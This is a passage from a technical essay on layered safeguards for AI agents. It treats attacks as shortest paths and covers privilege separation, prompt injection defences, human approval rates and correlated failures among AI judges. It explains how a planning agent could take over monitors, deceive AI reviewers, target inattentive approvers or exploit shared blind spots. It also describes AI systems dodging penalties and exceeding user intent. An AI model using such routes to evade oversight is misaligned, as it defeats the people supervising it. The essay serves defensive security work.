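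All these methods calculate the shortest path among the routes in the model. The real system has all of those routes and perhaps others, and adding routes can't make the shortest path longer, so the calculated length is an upper bound on the real shortest length if the modeled lengths are correct.

The analyst must not underestimate how difficult the actions are or include routes that don't exist. Either mistake can make the calculated path shorter than the true one, so that the system looks weaker than it is. Omitting a real route never has this effect.

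Hardening makes the problem of unnoticed routes worse. Suppose that the system with routes of 3, 4 and 9 hours also has a 6-hour route that nobody has noticed. Before any hardening, the calculated and true shortest paths are both 3 hours. After one unit of hardening on the shared step, the calculated length is 8 hours but the true length is 6. Two more units raise the calculated length to 13 hours and leave the true length at 6.

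A defender working from an incomplete model will tend to spend the budget on the routes in the model. As those get longer, the shortest route is more likely to be one the model leaves out. At some point, spending money to look for missing routes will do more good than spending it to harden known ones, although the defender can't tell from the model when that point has come.

### Counting unknown flaws

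One way to allow for unknown flaws is to assume that everything within an attacker's reach has one. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) took this approach when they first proposed k-zero-day safety. The metric, k, is the length of the shortest path to a given asset, measured in distinct unknown flaws. If k is 0, the attacker can succeed using known flaws alone. Conventional hardening tries to rule this out and treats all networks where it succeeds as equally secure, while k can distinguish between them.

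The metric depends on several assumptions, which Wang and colleagues set out in their 2013 version:

- Every service that other machines can reach contains an unknown flaw, and so does every firewall or other device that controls access.
- To use such a flaw, the attacker needs a connection to the service and a foothold on the machine at the other end.
- An attacker who succeeds gets all the privileges of the service.
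- Taking over a service and then the rest of its machine counts as one flaw if nothing isolates the service from the machine.

Most of these assumptions favour the attacker, which is sensible for a safety measure. But the analyst has to know what services and connections exist. If the analyst misses a connection, the true value of k may be lower than the calculated one but, by the argument above, never higher. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the metric requires a complete attack graph and that calculating k exactly is intractable. Wang and colleagues partly avoid the second problem by checking only whether an attacker needs at least a given number of unknown flaws, such as three. A program can do this fairly quickly even when it can't find the exact number.

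The metric can also show that a plausible measure wouldn't help. In the small network with an inner and an outer machine, all three routes need two different flaws once the administrator has restricted login requests. Running different login software on each machine, so that one flaw no longer opens both, wouldn't raise k. An attacker could still start at the outer machine's web server and would need only two flaws, one in the web server and one in the inner machine's login software.

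### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a reason to doubt that blocking known routes will ever be enough. It describes an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. The programmers find that it plans to give people heroin, so they penalise this. Once it is slightly more capable, the system considers cocaine. When the programmers penalise every drug on a list, it considers inventing a new one. When they penalise AI systems that give people drugs by force, it considers paying humans to do it. Each new plan differs from the old one just enough to avoid the penalty, because whatever made the old plan attractive is still there.

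The argument assumes that a system is searching for ways to satisfy some criterion, that the domain is too rich for anyone to list every similar option, and that the programmers cannot state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses is too simple, because anyone can check all the squares. The essay's real-life evidence is that when a profitable practice becomes illegal, people often adopt a very similar one that just complies with the letter of the law.

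In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano objected that sensible developers would not build a system to maximise something and then exclude bad solutions one at a time, because that design plainly would not work. The objection is fair when applied to the design of an AI system's goals, but it is less reassuring about layered safeguards, which by definition leave the planner as it is and block some of what it can do. The planner does not have to be a perfect maximiser either, since an agent that tries another command when the first one fails is already searching for a way around an obstacle.

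A better reply is that in interdiction, the defender expects the attacker to take the next-best route. The formula uses the shortest route left after the defender has acted, so a measure gets no credit for blocking one route if another is just as short. Letchford and Vorobeychik's program also looks for the attacker's best remaining plan each time it chooses a set of measures. A defender who used it would not be surprised by the second drug, as the programmers were, provided that drug was in the model.

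The reply works only where that condition holds. In a small, closed system such as noughts and crosses, an analyst may be able to list every possible action, and then the reply is complete. A system that includes people, the internet or large amounts of software is much more like the rich domains in the essay. Models also tend to leave out actions that differ only slightly from the ones they include. Suppose a model has a 10-hour route and a 20-hour route, and the defender blocks one action on the shorter route. The calculated length of the shortest route is now 20 hours. If a slightly different action does the same job but takes an hour longer, the true length is 11 hours.

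Interdiction also depends on what the defender chooses to protect, because it measures only the routes to a listed set of attacker goals. If the defender has not identified an outcome as harmful, the model will contain no routes to it and no measure of their length. Some of the trouble in the essay comes from harmful outcomes that the programmers had not thought to forbid.

Defenders can do better than the model by hardening a step that unknown routes must also use. If every route to a goal passes through one action, adding 5 hours to that action adds at least 5 hours to the true shortest path, even if nobody has mapped the routes. Defenders still have to be right that no route bypasses the action, in the way the platform route bypasses the approval rule. But other people can test that claim about a single action, which is easier than confirming that a map of the whole system is complete.

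### Safeguards that add routes

A safeguard can also make an attack easier, because it is a new part of the system that an attacker may be able to take over. Monitoring software often needs access to everything it monitors, and software that stops dangerous actions needs the power to interfere with other programs. Installing a safeguard creates a shorter route if the safeguard is easier to take over than the asset it protects and has enough power over that asset.

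In the graph, the safeguard adds length to existing links but also adds a node and some links of its own. Let L be the length of the shortest path beforehand and g the length that the safeguard adds to every existing route. Let t be the length of the route to taking over the safeguard, and h the length of what remains to be done with its powers. The new shortest path is

min(L + g, t + h)

and it is shorter than before whenever t + h is less than L. Take the system whose routes have lengths of 8, 9 and 9 hours after hardening. A monitoring program that adds 5 hours to each would appear to raise the shortest path to 13. If an attacker can take over the program in 6 hours and use its access to reach the goal in one more, the shortest path actually falls to 7.

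The same thing can happen to k. Wang and colleagues list many hardening options, including firewalls, extra security services and more varied software, and warn that none of them always raises k. For example, an administrator of their small network might install a monitoring service with full control of the inner machine and open the firewall so that an outside company can manage the service. Under the metric's assumptions, the service has an unknown flaw that gives full control of the machine to anyone who can reach the service and exploit it. An attacker who previously needed two unknown flaws would need only one.

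AI reviewers can have a similar effect. A reviewer that only comments on a coding agent's changes adds a check for the agent to get past. But if the reviewer's approval counts in place of a person's, as GitHub's option allows, an agent that deceives the reviewer has one fewer person to deceive.

Phillips and Swiler intended their graphs partly for predicting the effects of changes to a network, and a defender can use them to check a new safeguard before installing it. The defender has to add the safeguard to the graph as a possible target, with all the powers it will have and not just those it is supposed to use. If this reveals a shorter route, taking away some of those powers may remove it. For example, an attacker who takes over a monitor that can only read files and raise an alarm doesn't gain control of the machines, though the monitor may still leak what it reads. If the monitor needs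 the power to act, the defender can divide that power so that the monitor can't use it alone.

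## Separating privileges so that one compromise is not enough

Separating privileges is an old idea in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight principles for designing computers that several people share. Nobody knew how to build such a system without flaws, so the principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious.

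One of them is separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because its owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks protect safe-deposit boxes this way. In an attack tree, the second key turns one action into an AND node, so every route through the lock includes the effort of getting both keys. The second key lengthens the route only if getting one key doesn't also provide the other, a condition that the login on route A didn't meet.

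Least privilege means that every program and user has only the powers its job requires. If the planner takes over a component, it gains less and needs further actions to reach the goal, although the component is no harder to take over. In an attack graph, fewer links lead out of the state in which the planner controls that component.

Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The check may add little to the length of the route, but it stops the planner from going around the locks that other measures provide. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because they may keep using it after someone withdraws the permission.

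They also considered comparing an attacker's resources with the effort needed to get past a mechanism, which they called its work factor. This comparison is close to the idea of a margin. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, enough to discourage someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second would get through them all in less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that such calculations would often be possible, because attackers defeat many mechanisms indirectly, by waiting for a hardware failure or looking for a programming error, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take.

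### Splitting a program in two

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer remotely. A few of its operations, such as checking passwords, need superuser privileges, which give complete control of the machine. In early versions, the process that handled each connection kept these privileges the whole time, so an outsider who exploited a flaw in it could gain that control.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* how they divided the program. When somebody connects, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child process, which handles all the network traffic. Before login, the child has no access to any files, and it has to send a request to the monitor to check a password. The monitor tracks the login's progress, accepts only the requests permitted at each stage, and shuts down if it receives any other. At first, it permits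 only two requests. The child never receives the private key that proves the server's identity and can only request a signature made with it. After a successful login, a new child takes over with the privileges of the logged-in user.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the child before login therefore controls a process with almost no privileges. The attacker can still open network connections, collect some information about the machine and use up its resources. An attacker who exploits the child after login gets only the logged-in user's privileges. In both cases, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the monitor or the operating system, to take control of the machine. Provos and colleagues assume that the operating system is secure.

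A flaw in the monitor is much worse because the monitor still has superuser privileges. Some of its code also handles information from outsiders, such as passwords, so an attacker might be able to exploit a flaw there without taking over the child first. The split reduces the code in which one flaw is enough from about 26,000 lines to 8,391. If programming errors are spread evenly, about two thirds of them no longer give an attacker control of the machine. Provos and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the true share could be higher or lower because some code is more complicated or more exposed.

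OpenSSH's history provides better evidence. Provos and colleagues examined five flaws that had let attackers gain superuser privileges and concluded that separating privileges would have contained all five. Some of these flaws were discovered only after they had built the separation. One was in a compression library from another project, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. Five cases are not many, and the designers were assessing their own design. But the separation required changing only about 2% of the existing code and adding about 3,000 lines, and it made no significant difference to login time. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

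### Any k of n holders

A lock with two keys is the simplest case of k-of-n authorisation, in which a power has n holders and any k of them can use it together. Software can enforce this by counting approvals, as GitHub does for changes to code. Another way is to divide a secret key itself, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Shamir's method uses a straight line to share a secret among three people so that any two can recover it. The owner picks a random line whose value at zero is the secret and gives each person one point on it. Two points determine the line, but one does not. If recovery should take k people, the owner uses a curve that k points determine.

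The calculation uses arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 10, the secret is 7, and the line rises by 3 at each step. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 2 and 5, since 13 wraps around to 2 and 16 to 5. The first holder knows only that the line has the value 10 at 1. Every possible secret fits some line through that point, so she learns nothing about the secret. If she and the second holder combine their values, they can work out that the line rises by 3, because 10 + 3 wraps around to 2. They then subtract 3 from 10 to get the secret, 7.

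The holders have to combine their points on some machine, and whoever controls that machine at that moment gets the whole key. Similarly, someone who controls the software that counts approvals can take the platform route to an unexamined release without needing any of the approvers.

If an attacker compromises each holder with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least k of them is

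P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. For 2-of-3 with p = 0.1, this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If there is also a probability q that the attacker controls an administrator who can act for every holder, the total becomes q + (1 − q)P. The table uses q = 0.01. Its last column gives the chance that enough holders are available for legitimate use if each is present 95% of the time.

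| Rule | Compromise, independent holders | Compromise, with administrator | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 10% | 10.9% | 95% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 1.99% | 90.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 3.77% | 99.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 1.85% | 99.9% |

Requiring a second key cuts the chance of compromise tenfold but makes the lock unusable almost 10% of the time, about twice as often as with a single key. Requiring any two of three keys solves that problem but nearly triples the chance of compromise, because the attacker can choose which two holders to target. Requiring any three of five keys lowers both risks.

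The administrator removes much of that benefit. More than half of the 1.85% comes from the administrator alone, and the figure can't fall below 1% no matter how many holders there are. Applying the same rule to the administrator's powers would be a better use of money than adding a sixth and seventh holder.

The figures are probabilities, but a planner that chooses its targets will look for the easiest holders, so the path length is the total time to compromise the k easiest. If five holders would take 4, 6, 9, 15 and 20 hours to compromise, a 3-of-5 threshold takes 4 + 6 + 9 = 19 hours. Adding two holders who take 5 hours each, without raising the threshold, shortens the path to 14 hours. If compromising the administrator takes 12 hours, the shortest path is 12 hours in both cases.

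An attacker may also want to prevent the holders from acting, for instance from shutting down an agent. This requires blocking n − k + 1 holders, which is three for 3-of-5 but only one for 2-of-2. It therefore makes sense to require several people to release something dangerous but let any one of them stop it.

### The confused deputy

Dividing powers also fails if the holder of a power will use it for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler collected statistics on its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write in the directory where it kept them, which also held the company's billing records.

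Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging information, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer didn't have that permission, but needed only one ordinary command to cause the overwrite and didn't have to take over the compiler.

Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging information was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had two sources of authority, the customer and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Forbidding the name of the billing file wouldn't have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files and the staff could add more. The company first let programs choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon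 needed more than two.

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer has to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and can't give it one for the billing records without already having access to them. The compiler uses a separate capability for its statistics, so it can't mix up the customer's capability with its own.

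Listing a planner's own permissions therefore understates what it can do. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warn that a user called O'Hara may be able to read a file that his current permissions don't let him read, because he may be able to change those permissions, or change who can change them. Hardy's case shows that we must also consider every service O'Hara can use, so an attack graph needs links for everything those services could do at his request.

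An AI agent is very easy to confuse in this way because it acts with its user's authority but receives text from strangers together with the user's instructions. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material the agent will read. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental and unsolved weakness of language models.

### Dividing an agent's powers

CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the user's instructions from the data the agent reads. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it converts the user's request into a program in a restricted language similar to Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security policies at every step.

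Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to an address in a shared document. If the policy allows reports to go only to the user's contacts, the interpreter will refuse to send it anywhere else. Nothing in the document can change that, and the interpreter doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack. The protection is only as good as the policies and the interpreter, which has much the same role as the monitor in OpenSSH. The protection also doesn't ensure that the data is true, so a false figure in the document could still end up in the report.

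The approach is less useful for open-ended requests. If a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks, the email has to determine what the agent does next, which the design is meant to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum says more generally that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and that developers may want to combine them with classifiers.

Meta's simpler rule extends the earlier advice for preventing data leaks, which says an agent should lack at least one of three properties: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate with the outside. Meta broadens the second property to include access to sensitive systems and the third to include the ability to change things, and it applies the limit to each session.

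An agent that needs all three properties requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web, knows its user's private details, and makes bookings and payments, each of which the user must confirm. A research assistant can browse freely if it has no access to private data. A coding agent can access and change a company's internal systems if its developers filter what it reads by author.

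An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and gain access to internal systems only after permanently losing its ability to communicate. The order matters because untrustworthy text from the web stays in the agent's working memory after it stops browsing.

The rule mainly guards against outside attackers who want to use the agent, and does much less if the agent itself is the attacker. The internal coding agent follows the rule perfectly but can still access and change important systems, so it could do great harm without reading anything malicious. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

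More recent guidance applies least privilege to each task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a system that creates a token when somebody gives an agent a task. The token identifies the agent and the person and can specify what the task permits. The agent's software exchanges the token for narrower credentials, each of which works for a short time on one resource and for one kind of action. The credentials stay outside the text the model can see. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* similarly recommends that permissions start at zero and expire with the task. It also recommends that an agent never share its user's identity, because nobody could then give the agent and the user different permissions or tell which of them had acted.

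Expiring credentials can lengthen a path because the attacker loses some of the access already gained, whereas many attack graphs assume the attacker keeps it all. Someone who steals a one-hour credential and needs ten hours for the next action will have to steal another. But path lengths in expert hours don't measure elapsed time, and an AI agent might do ten hours of expert work before the credential expires. An agent on a legitimate task may also be able to obtain new credentials for as long as the task lasts, so expiry hinders a thief more than it hinders the agent.

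OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not cancel credentials that other services have already received, and that cancelling credentials doesn't stop work in progress. A company needs to be able to stop tasks and cancel credentials. Narrow permissions can be inconvenient for recurring work. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day, which would need its permissions granted again each time.

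Even narrow permissions can combine to allow an action nobody intended. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The service may be an approved supplier and the price may be within the agent's limit, so the agent could pay. But renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends independent approval for such cases.

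### How much length a human approval adds

A person who must approve an agent's action shares the power to take it, so the arithmetic for k-of-n rules applies. A careless approval counts as a compromise.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, while Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. The important measure is how often users reject dangerous commands.

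Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that Anthropic offers to replace these approvals blocked 89% of the same commands.

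The study supports a product that Anthropic sells. The testers were also working on other people's code, so they may have been less careful than with their own. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful.

If the result applies elsewhere, a routine approval lengthens the route very little. An action that takes 2 hours per attempt would take about 2.3 hours on average against a reviewer who stops 13.6% of attempts, and 2.1 hours once that rate has fallen to 5%. Against the classifier, it would take about 18 hours. These figures use the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for repeated attempts.

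Requiring more people doesn't help much if they are all this inattentive. Two independent reviewers would both approve the dangerous command about 75% of the time, and it would take 32 to bring that below 1%. If each reviewer failed only 10% of the time, two would both fail 1% of the time. When approval is split among separate parties, each added reviewer lengthens the path, but a planner may only need to send each of them an ordinary-looking request.

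Users can also give up their role as approvers altogether. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission requests. Those sessions lose the only separate party on the path, even though the product still has the approval feature.

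Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated the problem with their principle of psychological acceptability, which holds that a protection mechanism should be easy enough for people to routinely use correctly. It is easier to approve dozens of requests a day than to review them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions, although many rejections may have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI recommends telling reviewers what an action will do, what it will affect and where any data will go. Microsoft advises developers to specify in code when an agent needs approval, because a model that makes this decision itself could be persuaded not to ask.

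Asking less often is unlikely to be enough by itself, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The classifier is more consistent, and it doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for an action. But in a separate test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It also doesn't check some actions, such as edits to files in the user's project, because people can review those later.

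A developer could require approval from both the classifier and a person. The counts from Anthropic's experiment imply that the two together would have missed 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 116 for the classifier alone, so the person would have caught only six more. A second automated reviewer might catch more than that, unless it made the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but these reviewers would have to be far more careful than the testers were to lengthen the route around the safeguards by much.

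## Whether layers fail independently

The human testers in Anthropic's experiment caught six of the commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to catch those commands as any others. Presumably many of the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to notice.

Designers often estimate the joint miss rate, the share of harmful attempts that every layer misses, by multiplying the layers' separate miss rates. To show why this is attractive, Dung and Mai compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail at once only one time in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Multiplying is correct only if an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any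 other to get past the next.

### Attempts that are hard to catch

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that separately built programs can fail together at a higher rate than the product of their individual failure rates, even if they share no parts and their builders never communicate. This happens whenever some cases are harder than others for all the programs, and the same reasoning applies to safeguards.

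Suppose that half of all harmful attempts are easy to catch and half are hard. Each of two layers misses 1% of the easy attempts and 39% of the hard ones, so it misses 20% overall. Even if the layers fail independently on any given attempt, both miss 0.01% of the easy attempts and 15.2% of the hard ones, which averages 7.6%. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 4%. The second layer misses 38% of the attempts that get past the first, rather than its usual 20%, because 39 of every 40 of those attempts are hard.

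| Layers | Predicted by multiplying | All attempts | Hard attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.6% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.45% | 0.90% |

Each extra layer still helps, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the number of layers grows. With five layers, the true rate is about 14 times the predicted rate.

A planner that can tell which attempts are hard to catch will make only those, so it faces the rates in the last column. Suppose each attempt takes 2 hours and the planner can repeat it freely. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates predicts that 4% of attempts succeed, which implies an average of 50 hours to get one through. But the layers together miss 15.2% of hard attempts, so the average is about 13 hours. A defender who relied on the 4% figure would overestimate the length of this path almost fourfold.

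Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, derives a general formula for a programmer who may introduce a flaw and a tester who may miss it. The same algebra works for two layers. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that each layer misses attempt x. If the layers fail independently on any given attempt, then

joint miss rate = average of a × average of b + Cov(a, b)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when both layers tend to miss the same attempts. In the example it is 3.6 percentage points, the difference between 7.6% and 4%. When both layers' miss rates rise with the same underlying difficulty, the covariance can't be negative, so multiplying the two miss rates never overestimates the joint miss rate.

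Littlewood and Miller pointed out in 1989 that the covariance can be negative if designers deliberately use different methods. Suppose the second layer's method has the opposite weakness, missing 39% of the attempts that are easy for the first layer and 1% of those that are hard for it. Each layer still misses 20% overall, but together they miss only 0.39% of attempts of either kind, about a tenth of the predicted 4%. A planner gains nothing by choosing one kind over the other. Different methods could achieve this in principle, but designers still have to find methods whose weaknesses differ in this way.

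### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides each result, so that one team's mistake does no harm. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate with each other, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to authorise an interceptor launch. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases.

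*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that versions failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. Later work by Knight and Leveson's team found that a few kinds of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations, caused most of these shared failures.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a preliminary test of 200 cases. Of a million further cases, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

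Using different programming languages did not prevent programs from failing on the same cases. Both programs failed at least once in 146 pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Some other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare certain angles.

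Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. That drop overstates the benefit of voting, because more than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs can always outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

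The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, because at least two of their members failed on each. These cases were rare among a million random tests, but a planner that knew about the mistake could produce such a case every time. Layered safeguards have an advantage over voting programs here, because they usually fail only if every layer misses the attempt.

### A common cause behind several failures

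Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to programs that share nothing but the cases they handle, but real safeguards often depend on the same equipment or people. OscarD's Effective Altruism Forum essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025) gives the example of alarms, cameras and digital locks that all use one power supply. A power cut would be a common cause of failure for all of them.

Reliability engineers describe such dependence with the beta factor, β. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines it as the conditional probability that a common cause defeats the other channels too. In a simple model, β is the share of one layer's failures whose cause also defeats the other layers. If two layers each fail with probability p, then

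probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose p is 1% and β is 10%. The common cause contributes 0.1% and the independent failures contribute about 0.008%, for a total of 0.108%. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of almost eleven.

A third layer of the same kind would lower the total only to 0.1%, and adding more would not bring it below that, but halving β would roughly halve the total. In the security system, a second power supply could therefore help more than any number of extra cameras. A k-of-n rule has a similar floor if one administrator can act for every holder.

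The beta factor suits accidental failures better than deliberate ones. A planner that knows about the common cause can target it, so the useful figure for the defender is the length of the route to the locks' shared power supply. That route may be shorter than the route past even one lock.

### Rules and model judges for agent actions

Yang's preprint, published in October 2026, tests whether the error rates of safeguards for AI agents multiply, as they would if the safeguards failed independently. It uses 1,119 written descriptions of agent actions, each labelled allow, warn or block. Only the 560 actions labelled block count towards the joint miss rate.

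The safeguards are a rule layer and four language models that act as judges. The rule layer, which comes from AgentTrust, a system Yang helped develop, compares the text of an action with 174 patterns without using a language model. The judges read the same action and return a verdict, without seeing the descriptions people had written to explain the cases.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions labelled block, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If the two layers failed independently, 1.4% of these actions would get past both, and 1.3%, or seven actions, did. Another judge also missed 10.5%. If the two judges failed independently, 1.1% would get past both, but 5.2%, or 29 actions, did. So an action that got past one judge had about an even chance of getting past the other.

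Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product, and n is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052, so n is about 1.3. For the rule layer and the judge, n is about 2.1. Since this is above 2, they missed slightly fewer actions together than independence predicts.

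The results depend on how one treats a verdict of "review", which sends the action to a human. Yang calculates everything twice, first counting these actions as caught and then as missed.

| Layers | Equivalent layers, review counts as caught | Equivalent layers, review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21–1.57 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
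| Rules and four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

The last row is very uncertain because all five layers missed the same action only twice. The number for completely overlapping layers can also be above 1. This happens when one layer is much more accurate than the other, even though all of its misses are among the other's. For the pairs in the right-hand column, complete overlap would give between 1.01 and 1.17, so this effect is too small to explain the difference between the two kinds of pair.

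One judge returned a verdict of "review" for 47 of the 560 actions, far more than the others. Counting these as caught makes it look like the most accurate judge, with a miss rate of 1.4%, but counting them as missed raises the rate to 9.8%. Which rate is more accurate depends on what the human reviewer does next. If reviewers are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 9.8% is closer to the truth.

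Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with another judge was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers on the stricter count, about the same as pairing two judges from one company.

A layer's own accuracy also did not reliably show how much it would add to the other layers. Yang extended the rule layer with patterns for cloud computing, which reduced its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. But the extension caught nothing that a set of three judges had missed, because every judge already caught nearly all the actions it newly caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions but caught a few that sets of three judges had missed. Yang therefore recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the whole set.

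This is reasonable advice, but the evidence for the rule layer has weaknesses. Yang found no detectable connection between the rule layer's errors and the judges', but the data did not meet the standard Yang had set in advance for how close to independence the results had to be. The rule layer's developers had also tuned it on one of the three collections of actions and added rules after seeing its failures on another. On the third, which it was not designed for, it missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. Even if its errors are independent, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions its partner misses.

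Yang also tested the layers on risky commands collected by another research team. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rule layer and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on the main data. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19, compared with 0.08 to 0.33 on the main data. Combining rules with a judge was still better than combining judges, but the multiplication no longer gave a good estimate.

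Cases that are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, account for an uncertain share of the overlap between judges. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts the reviews. Yang also found that, for one judge, a provider had answered 50 of 112 batches of requests with a different model from the one requested. The layers someone measures may therefore differ from the layers later in use.

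Most importantly, Yang's figures describe a fixed collection of actions, and nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards. Yang warns that a value near 2 gives no assurance against an attacker who looks for actions that both layers miss. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports results for an attacker who adapted to each of seven safeguards. No pair of safeguards had failures that were measurably more alike than those from two runs of the same attack against an unprotected model.

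### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

If capable models tend to miss the same things, adding a second judge may help less when both judges are capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models, two wrong models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

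Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes overlapped more as accuracy grew, across 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, and adjusted for accurate models agreeing more often because both are right. Harder questions seemed to explain little of the trend.

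Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier. They also compared existing models, so they don't show that improving a model causes its mistakes to become more typical. An agent's actions are more varied than four possible answers, so judges have more ways to differ. Still, Yang's results show considerable overlap among more recent judges on a task much closer to real oversight.

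Despite the trend, better judges can still improve a set of safeguards, though the set improves far less than each judge does. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and half of what one misses also gets past the other, so both miss 5%. If their successors each miss only 5%, but four fifths of what one misses also gets past the other, the joint miss rate falls by only a fifth, to 4%, even though each judge's miss rate has halved.

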